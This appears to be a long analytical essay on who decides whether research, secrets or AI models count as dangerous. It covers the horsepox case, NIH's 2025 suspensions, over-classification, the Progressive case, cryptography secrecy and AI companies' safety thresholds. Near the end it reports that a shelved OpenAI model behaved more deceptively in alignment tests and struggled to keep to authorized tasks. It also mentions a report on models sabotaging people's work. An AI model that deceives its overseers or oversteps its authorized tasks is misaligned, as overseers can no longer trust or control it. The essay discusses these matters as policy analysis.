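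The American screens did not cover the horsepox case. In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a paper describing how they had recreated horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The work at the University of Alberta cost about $100,000, with funding from Tonix, an American drug company. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is a relative of smallpox, and critics said the paper would help someone recreate smallpox in the same way.

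Evans and his colleagues wanted to make a safer smallpox vaccine. They said it was already clear from advances in DNA synthesis that someone could build a poxvirus, and that governments needed to know. Evans had told a World Health Organization committee about the work in 2016, and the journal's reviewers of dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

American policy at the time covered 15 listed agents and toxins, and horsepox wasn't one of them, so any fault was in the criterion. The 2024 and 2026 policies both cover extinct pathogens, but they still wouldn't apply to a privately funded laboratory in Canada.

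### The 2025 review of NIH's projects

After the executive order of May 2025, different people applied the same definition to the same research, which was close to a natural experiment. NIH had to find projects that might be dangerous gain-of-function research and suspend their funding. Its leaders asked for a list from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the NIH institute that funds most of this work.

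The institute's staff listed projects that could meet the definition, then judged which ones did and removed the rest. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director and an influenza researcher, ordered them to submit the full list for suspension. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said the staff had "inappropriately" judged the projects, because a later policy was supposed to determine which ones were dangerous.

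The resulting list of suspensions included more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis. Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter to the White House. The group also cited a Washington Post report that officials had added some studies after reviewers deemed them safe.

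Universities also searched for dangerous projects at the same time. NIH (2025) gave every institution it funded until 30 June, less than two weeks after the notice, to find any that NIH had not already identified. The University of Michigan (2025) required researchers who thought their work might qualify to fill in a self-assessment or contact the biosafety committee's staff, who would help decide. Universities could add projects to NIH's list but not remove any, and NIH said it would accept no requests for exceptions.

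NIH's statement doesn't give the number of projects the staff removed or the number the universities added. The 40 suspensions can't be divided by the staff's shorter list to get an error rate. The 172 additional awards can't simply be counted as projects that researchers had failed to notice, because those awards were only candidates for suspension.

The staff and Memoli also seem to have applied different standards. The staff asked whether each project met the definition, while Memoli wanted every project that might meet it, so a project could belong on Memoli's list but not the staff's without anyone having made a mistake. Memoli's approach, precautionary designation, treats uncertain cases as dangerous until someone has examined them.

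Tuberculosis research shows how broad the range of studies that could potentially meet the order's definition is. The definition includes making an agent resistant to useful drugs, if the work could have serious consequences for society. Scientists often breed resistant strains of the tuberculosis bacterium to learn how a drug works or why it fails. The staff could reasonably have decided that a given study of this kind posed no such danger, but it would be harder to show that the study had no potential to meet the definition.

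In a joint letter led by ASM, scientific societies complained that the suspended research was already under close review and that stopping it would slow development of treatments and diagnostics. The societies represent the researchers, and the institute had chosen to fund the projects, so the societies and the institute's staff both had reasons to prefer a short list. NIH's leaders had reasons to prefer a long one, because missing a dangerous project would have meant disobeying the president.

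An independent review of all the suspended projects would be the best evidence on who was right, and the 2026 policy provides for one. It had not happened by 28 July 2026, when NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that everything identified in 2025 remained paused. By then the suspension, which was supposed to be temporary, had lasted more than a year. Any project that the reviewers eventually clear will have lost that time, even if suspending it was a sensible precaution.

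### What the controls cost research

The 2014 pause drew similar complaints. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, told NPR that he would start no new projects and hoped the issues around the research, which he considered important to public health, would be resolved (*U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research*, 2014). Other scientists objected that the pause had stopped work few people thought dangerous. MERS researchers, for example, needed a version of the virus that made mice ill to test treatments, but adapting the virus to mice counted as making it more harmful to a mammal.

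The New York Times reported in 2017 that the pause stopped 21 projects and that NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Exempting nearly half of the projects suggests that the criterion was too broad. But the ten may still have been dangerous, because NIH could exempt a project if the work was urgently needed for public health or national security.

There is better data on the select agent rules, which require American laboratories to register with the government to keep certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Congress tightened the rules after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001, and staff who handle the agents now need background checks. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, the rules apply regardless of who pays for the research. According to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*, the government expected them to affect more than 1,500 institutions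 and cost each one between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year.

Beatrice Dias and colleagues tried to measure the effect on science in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the law changed in 2002. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list. If the rules had driven scientists away, the numbers of papers and authors on the listed pathogens should have fallen.

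Both numbers rose. More institutions also worked together, and research did not become concentrated in a few large centres, as some people had feared. But authors entered and left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research, and each paper cost much more. Anthrax research fell from about 17 papers per million dollars of US funding to three, and Ebola research from 14 to six. The authors described this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research.

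The rules probably caused some of that increase, but the study can't show how much. After the anthrax letters, the government spent heavily on biodefence, including secure laboratories and vaccine and drug development, which produce few papers per dollar. A field whose budget grows that quickly may also get less from each extra dollar, even without new rules. The extra funding could have hidden a loss of output, because the number of papers might have risen further under looser rules.

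Hardly anyone disputes that anthrax and Ebola are dangerous, so the study is also about the burden of designation in general. Unnecessarily designating a milder organism would impose similar paperwork and security costs on the people who study it, but improve safety less.

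## State secrets, where officials decide what to classify

Exporters and biologists make at least the first judgement about their own work. In the United States, government officials make nearly all the judgements about what information to classify, or mark as secret. They mostly classify what their own agencies write and collect, so the system is closer to self-designation by a government than to outside designation. In the cases that come to light, officials tend to rate their own documents too strictly, unlike exporters, who tend to rate their own products too leniently.

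### Who may classify, and on what test

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for most secrets. It was still in force in August 2025, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). In May 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) still listed modernizing the classification system as a goal.

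Only an original classification authority can decide that new information is secret. The president, the vice president, agency heads and a few other officials have this power and can delegate it in writing. Agencies reported 1,661 delegations for fiscal year 2024. According to INFOdocket's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012), 2,362 people had this power in 2011. At one agency, inspectors found four officials who had not used the power in nearly 15 years.

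The information must meet three conditions. The government must own or control it, or someone must have produced it for the government. It must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons, intelligence or weaknesses in infrastructure. And the official must reasonably expect that disclosure would damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage" and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The official doesn't have to weigh that harm against what the public would gain from knowing.

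An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one who is unsure of the level must choose the lower one. This is the opposite of precautionary designation. The rule is hard to enforce because the order gives nobody a right to go to court over it.

Most classified documents never go before an original authority. Someone who quotes a Secret report in an email copies its marking, or looks up the topic in a guide that an original authority has approved. This is derivative classification, and most people with a security clearance can do it. For fiscal 2011, agencies reported about 127,000 original decisions and 92 million derivative ones. Those counts are rough, and CIGIE's *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the council of the agencies' internal watchdogs, lists problems with such statistics at ten of 13 agencies.

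### How much secrecy is unnecessary

The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general to review their agencies' classification twice, in 2013 and 2016. The executive order on classification does not define over-classification, so the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013) used the working definition of marking information as classified when it fails at least one of the order's conditions. Four of the reviews give counts that can be compared.

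| Agency and year | Classified documents checked | Over-classified | Other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense, 2013 | 220 | At most 23 (10%) | 70% had a discrepancy of some kind |
| State, 2013 | 34 | 1 (3%) | No count given |
| Agency for International Development, 2013 | 21 | 0 | 16 had incorrect markings |
| Energy, 2016 | 232 | At most 17 (7%) | 153 had marking errors |

The Defense and Energy figures are upper limits for over-classification because the inspectors counted it together with other mistakes. One Defense document was an analysis of a publicly available report on corruption. Another was a template that was marked Secret even when filled in only to state that there was nothing significant to report.

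The larger percentages mostly reflect paperwork errors, though people sometimes misquote them as rates of needless secrecy. At the Defense Department, the most common problem was in the block of text that identifies who classified a document and on what authority. The Information Security Oversight Office found errors in 34% of the 161 documents it inspected in fiscal 2024, and the most common was a missing list of sources.

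GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) came closer to examining whether the secrecy was justified. Its auditors questioned the classification of 29 of 111 Defense Department documents (26%). They did not select the documents at random, and their questions do not prove that the classifications were wrong.

Officials who guess at the rate give much higher numbers. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information was over-classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, said three-quarters of the classified material the commission read was over-classified. In 1997 a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded unanimously that the government kept too many secrets for too long. The best-known figure in its report is also a guess. Rodney McDaniel, a former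 executive secretary of the National Security Council, put the share of classification that was for the legitimate protection of secrets at only 10%.

The guesses of 50 to 90% may be exaggerated, since people remember absurd secrets better than sensible ones. But the inspectors who found rates of 0 to 10% also mainly measured errors in applying the criteria, and much of the needless secrecy may be in the classification guides. If a guide says that a harmless topic is Secret, everyone who follows it has made a correct derivative decision, and a reviewer who compares the document with the guide will find nothing wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticized the Defense review for treating classification as a matter of procedure. Steven Aftergood, the federation's secrecy specialist, told the Huffington Post (2014)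 that the inspectors had "asked the wrong question".

Secrecy can also make it hard to check whether documents are classified correctly. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General sampled 49 documents at the department but lacked the clearances to see the sources for 33 of them. None of the other 16 was misclassified.

Appeals suggest a higher error rate. Someone whose request to declassify a document is refused by an agency can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the departments of State, Defense and Justice and three other offices. In fiscal 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents. It declassified 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agency on seven, so it released something from 79% of them. Those 26 documents made up 398 of the 436 pages, but 258 of those pages were in the six documents released only in part.

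Requesters choose which refusals to appeal, so the 79% can't be applied to classified documents in general. Many of the documents are also old. One set was about American involvement in Laos in 1961, and an official could have been right to classify it then even if the panel was right to release it now. Keeping a document classified too long is still over-designation, but a correct first decision doesn't prevent it. About 1,200 appeals were waiting. The panel decided 14 that year and closed 44 others without a ruling. At that pace, the backlog would take about 20 years to clear even with no new appeals.

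### Why officials mark too high

An official who discloses a secret can lose their clearance and job and, under the Espionage Act, be imprisoned for up to ten years. The executive order on classification also allows penalties for classifying something improperly, including suspension without pay. But none of the 13 inspectors general reported that an agency had punished a bad classification decision, and none found an agency that rewarded accurate ones.

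The Defense inspectors asked people who do derivative classification whether they had seen similar information marked at different levels. More than 60% had, and most of those used the higher level in their own documents, which the inspectors called a "better-safe-than-sorry approach". The order's rule for doubtful cases favors the lower level. An exporter who classifies a laser too strictly loses sales, but an official who unnecessarily marks an email Secret loses almost nothing. The people affected are colleagues, who can't share the email, and the public, who can't read it.

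Overclassification has causes besides fear of punishment. Some email software at Defense filled in a default marking that users could accept without thinking. Officials might also use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts, which the order forbids, but the Defense inspectors did not believe this explained the cases they found.

### Secrets that officials missed

The inspectors sampled only documents that somebody had already classified, so they could find a Top Secret report marked Secret but not a secret that nobody had marked. The Energy Department's finding of no under-classified documents in 2016 is therefore weak evidence that officials rarely fail to classify what they should.

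Public archives provide better evidence. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office audited a program in which agencies had withdrawn at least 25,315 records from public access at the National Archives. The auditors examined 1,353 of them and judged that 64% clearly met the standard for secrecy, 24% clearly did not and 12% were questionable. So some officials had released real secrets, and others had withdrawn harmless records while looking for those secrets. The percentages apply only to records that agencies had already flagged as suspicious.

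In a larger search of public files, Energy Department reviewers had surveyed more than 200 million pages by 2006 and found about 6,600 that contained classified nuclear information, or roughly one in 30,000. Critics said many of these pages contained harmless history, such as where the United States had once stationed weapons. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because a single page can hold a weapon design.

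### Nuclear knowledge and the *Progressive* case

The executive order doesn't reach most privately funded research, because the government neither owns nor controls it. The main exception is nuclear research, which is covered by a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. The act defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, without an official having to classify it, and it stays secret until the government removes it from the category. In 2001 the Energy Department applied the rule to a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed privately.

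The rule's main test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used unclassified reading, interviews and tours of weapons plants to figure out how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish the result. An academic saw a draft and passed it to the Energy Department, which asked the magazine to remove parts of it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

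Morland's lawyers argued that the material was already public. The government answered that Morland's combination of the facts was restricted data even if each fact was public. In March Judge Robert Warren barred publication, reasoning that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's First Amendment rights, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war.

The government's case then weakened when a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped the suit, and Morland's article appeared in November. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government can forbid people to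 publish nuclear ideas of their own.

Nobody has shown that the article helped a country build a hydrogen bomb, which also requires an ordinary atomic bomb and a large industry. Such help would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove the officials were wrong about the danger. The case does show that a rule covering everybody can fail to keep a secret once several people can work it out independently.

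### Patents and cryptography papers

The government can also impose secrecy on a private inventor who applies for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, agencies can renew it, and violating it can be punished with up to two years in prison. Nearly 5,800 orders were in force at the end of fiscal 2017, many on inventions the government had paid for.

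In 1978 the government issued two secrecy orders on civilian work in cryptography, the mathematics of codes. One covered a device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other a voice scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle. The government lifted both within months, after the inventors went to the press. In 1987 the Army obtained an order against three Israeli researchers whose method let people prove their identity without revealing a password. They had already lectured on it abroad. The government withdrew that order within days, reportedly after the National Security Agency (NSA) stepped in. The inventors in these three cases had a way to protest. An engineer at a defense contractor might have had good reason not to, so we can't tell from the public cases how many of the other orders were unnecessary.

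The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the government, worried that academic papers would help foreign governments protect their messages. Its director, Bobby Inman, wanted legal power to restrict publication. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended a milder system in which authors would send papers to the agency before publication but could refuse any changes it requested. One member of the group, Davida, dissented.

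The NSA seems to have objected to few papers, and many researchers never submitted theirs for review. Its objections were also hard to enforce. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Xerox scientist Ralph Merkle. A reviewer gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, who posted it online. Ideas from the open literature of those years now protect internet banking and shopping, so a binding NSA veto could have done a lot of harm. How much intelligence the NSA lost because those ideas were public is secret.

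The NSA did sometimes know more than the researchers. In 1974 IBM engineers who were designing a cipher for the government discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack many ciphers by comparing how they scramble similar messages. The NSA already knew about it. After talking to the agency, IBM kept the method secret, and no one published it until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir released their own version in 1990. IBM had designed its cipher to resist the attack, but for those 16 years designers elsewhere didn't know to defend against it.

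### The discoveries of December 2026

AI companies have now faced the same choice as IBM. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Both plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

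In the 1980s, the NSA looked for danger in papers that most of the researchers thought were harmless, but here the discoverers raised the alarm about their own work. The government's power to overrule them was limited. It can't classify private research under the executive order unless it owns or controls the results, the nuclear rule doesn't cover codes, and a secrecy order requires a patent application, though export controls could restrict transfers abroad. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classifying must send it to an agency, which has 30 days to decide. However, the companies did not present this as government-funded work or disclose whether any of it is now classified.

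Officials described the danger inconsistently. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies including the NSA announced on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive information. Both could be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

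The companies' choice counts in favour of self-designation, since they reported a danger that outsiders might not have found for some time. But it also served their own interests, because their businesses depend on the same encryption and they could withhold the method without giving up a product. Deciding that a whole model was too dangerous to sell would be a harder test. One announcement is also not enough to estimate how often AI companies report such discoveries, because outsiders would not know about a company that made a similar one and kept quiet.

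Secrecy may also delay others for less time than it did in IBM's case. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, and both acknowledged that labs outside the United States are doing this research too. If others can soon repeat the work, withholding the methods mainly helps by giving people time to replace the vulnerable codes.

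## AI companies' safety frameworks, where the developer writes and applies the threshold

An AI company normally decides whether its model is dangerous by following a safety framework, a policy that the company writes and publishes. Exporters also classify their own products, but they have to use the government's list. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, and nine included capability thresholds. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, but they still choose the thresholds.

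### How a company rates its own model

The company first names threats, or ways its model could lead to severe harm. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. For each threat, the company writes a threshold, and its staff then test whether the model reaches it. To test Claude 3.7 Sonnet against the biological threshold, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could do parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions.

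In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its public policy log that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, including letting it reason step by step and keeping the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. But mistakes of this kind all make under-designation more likely, and they don't lose the company any sales.

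After the tests, the company can conclude that the model is below the threshold, declare that the model has met it, or make a precautionary designation because it can't show that the model is below it. Anthropic made precautionary designations more likely in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. An argument can use better evidence than a fixed test, but it is harder for an outsider to check because the people making it also choose which evidence counts.

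At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the employee in charge of the safety policy then make "the ultimate determination". They report it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs.

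A model that reaches OpenAI's "High" level can't go on sale until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. For biological weapons risks, Anthropic's equivalent is a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes filters that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users and tighter security around the model's weights.

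The safeguards also have to cover everyone who uses the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards on platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but it retroactively raised its February 2026 rating of its models' risk from "very low" to "low".

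A company can also change what a designation commits it to. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this rule with a list of its own plans and a more demanding list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. As a result, a designation at the highest thresholds now binds Anthropic less than it used to. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the change the policy's most significant update yet.

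### One model, four thresholds for biological weapons

Most frameworks cover biological weapons, but they define the danger differently. The Google DeepMind and Meta entries below come from the versions that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Company | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Not specified |
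| OpenAI ("High") | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Meta | Depends on the scenario | Carry out a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Whether the model "uniquely" enables it |

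A hypothetical model gives a biology graduate reliable instructions for making enough of a known toxin to kill dozens of people. It doesn't help with spreading the toxin, and a free model from another company already gives the same instructions. OpenAI would probably have to rate this model "High", because it lets a novice create a known threat that they couldn't have created with the tools of 2021. Anthropic probably wouldn't count it as meeting its threshold, since the toxin is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and the model doesn't help anyone deploy it. Google DeepMind's answer would depend on whether dozens of deaths count as harm at a severe scale.

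Meta's condition is the hardest to meet. Its framework commits the company to stop development if a model reaches the "critical" level and Meta can't reduce the risk. But the framework bases its thresholds on how far the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The imaginary model would not qualify, because people could get the same instructions elsewhere. Meta defines its lower levels by how much a model helps someone progress towards such a scenario.

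Meta's approach has some merit, since restricting one of several equally helpful models may protect nobody. The short-lived American export rule on model weights had a similar exemption for models no better than the best published one. But if every company reasoned this way, each could point to the others' models, and none would have to act. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 avoids this problem, because a dangerous model stays over the threshold however common such models become. But it could also keep a model classed as dangerous after the restrictions have stopped doing any good.

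All four companies could apply their own criteria to the imaginary model correctly and still disagree, so none of them would have under-designated it. Even two companies with the same wording might disagree, because phrases such as Anthropic's "significantly help" and OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance leave staff to judge how much help is enough.

### How Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research

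An AI that could do AI research might advance its own development faster than people could make it safe. Anthropic has had a threshold for this capability since 2024 and has changed it several times.

| Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: a model can fully automate entry-level AI research, or can dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI |
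| 3.0, February 2026 | The wording includes compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI gave significant help |

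Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In 2024 Anthropic concluded that the abilities it had first worried about didn't need ASL-3 safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompted more testing. It added the threshold for AI research in the same update.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic ruled that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research. It also admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. Partly to avoid relying on those judgements alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. Two weeks later it rewrote its whole safety policy and dropped the threshold for entry-level research. The new policy still covers sabotage, in a separate entry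 for AI systems with enough access and ability to cause a catastrophe that way. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't do so.

Readers noticed that the February wording about compressing two years of progress into one could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. Doubling researchers' productivity may fall far short of doubling the pace of capability gains, because researchers may run into other limits, such as a shortage of computing power. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years of gains into one, for an 81-fold gain.

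The July change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dealt with cases where AI could count as doubling the pace of progress even though progress was no faster than before. Suppose that an index of AI capabilities never rose by more than 10 points a year before AI helped with research. Other sources of progress now contribute less, so the index would rise by only 5 points a year without AI's help, but with that help it still rises by 10. Under the April wording, AI has doubled the pace. Under the July wording, the index would have to rise by 20. The July version also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely to lead" to even greater acceleration, while the April version required only that it "could lead" to it.

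Anthropic had a good reason for the July change. It wanted the threshold to identify the point at which AI starts improving itself at a dramatically increasing rate, and AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere may never reach that point. The company also made the change openly. It published the new wording with an explanation and discussed the updated threshold near the beginning of its August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy after consulting the trust. Some other updates in 2026 gave outsiders more of a role. Since April, for example, the trust has been able to request an external review of a risk report.

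But the April and July changes both made the threshold harder to meet, or at least ruled out the easier reading of it, when Anthropic's models were getting close to it. The August risk report covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR later found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, and that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November.

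The wording also affects how much outsiders see. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold, it must let an external reviewer see the private version of the risk report if it removes important information from the public version. Making the threshold harder to meet can therefore delay a compulsory outside check, though Anthropic can still invite reviewers earlier.

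In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz found the new wording for automated research harder to follow but acceptable. Mowshowitz was more worried about Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which the company had revised in May. A model now meets that threshold if it could stand in for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. This criterion could miss other ways a model might help such a team.

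Mowshowitz also expects that if any leading AI company's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Companies sometimes need to relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But Mowshowitz wants them to meet a much higher standard before they do, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. He also wants them to accept some real disadvantages from rules they now think are mistaken.

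Anthropic's reasons for the July change are convincing enough that it would have been sensible a year earlier. Because of its timing, outsiders can't tell whether the company was fixing a bad definition or avoiding an unwelcome result. A company could remove much of this doubt by rating its current models under both the old and new wording and publishing both results. If the models were under the threshold either way, the change did not affect their rating.

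OpenAI has also changed its criteria, removing persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It now deals with that risk through rules on how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigns, and investigations into misuse. A model could become dangerously good at manipulating people without crossing any threshold in the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the same update, calls the "High" threshold for hacking vague and points out that it requires a model to automate attacks. AI might make human hackers far more effective before it can automate attacks itself.

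### When companies rated their own models as dangerous

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. It could no longer rule out that the model was over its biological weapons threshold, as it had for every earlier model, though it had not established that the model was over it. In one of its trials, people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored 63% on average, against 25% for those who had only the internet. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, had the ordinary safeguards.

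OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had warned in June that its next models could reach the "High" level for biology. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but said it was acting out of caution.

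Both companies put the products on sale with the extra safeguards, so the designations didn't stop either launch. But the companies had to pay for the filters and risk annoying biologists whose legitimate questions were blocked. The decisions are good evidence that companies will accept a moderate burden when they are unsure whether a model is over the threshold. It is still unknown whether either model was, so the companies may have over-designated them.

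In August 2026 OpenAI went further with Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under the company's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded it could not rule this out. The next day, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Slowing research on its next flagship model was probably a greater burden on OpenAI than adding filters to a finished product would have been.

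In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Because of the hacking risk, Anthropic withheld it from the public and gave access to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in important systems before attackers did. Anthropic gave up the sales a general release would have brought in.

No threshold in Anthropic's policy required it to withhold the model. The policy has no threshold for hacking, an omission that Mowshowitz calls odd. The company's caution counts in favour of its judgement, but if no rule requires a company to withhold a model, it can release the next one without violating its policy.

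OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, having planned to release it in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. These are faults in the model's behaviour rather than dangerous abilities, and customers would not have wanted them either, so safety and commercial interest partly coincided. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the decision delayed its release plans by only a few weeks.

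Critics have suspected other motives for such decisions since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would misuse it. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its capabilities to customers and investors. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would favour it.

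Publicity could explain an announcement, but it less easily explains why a company would also pause internal work or turn away customers. A company that only wanted attention could have called its model frightening and sold it anyway. It's hard to judge how much the company gives up, though, because it can keep using a model that it doesn't sell. Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger internal model that it called "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz suggests that the model may have been too dangerous to release, that it may have been specialized for internal work, or that Anthropic may not have wanted to speed up others' progress.

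As with the encryption discoveries, these cases can't show how often companies choose caution, because a company that persuaded itself a dangerous model was safe would have had no reason to announce it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made good decisions about what to release, and expects them to treat an obviously risky model as dangerous even if it is technically under a threshold. If that is right, and they also find ways around thresholds that seem too strict, the written criteria matter less than how dangerous a company's leaders believe a model is.

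## What outside reviewers found when they checked the companies' ratings

A company's announcements show which of its models it considers dangerous, but an outsider has to examine the evidence to find out whether the company is right. METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of safety frameworks, has done this several times at Anthropic. Its reviews are the most direct evidence available on how well an AI company rates its own models.

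### The pilot review of 2025

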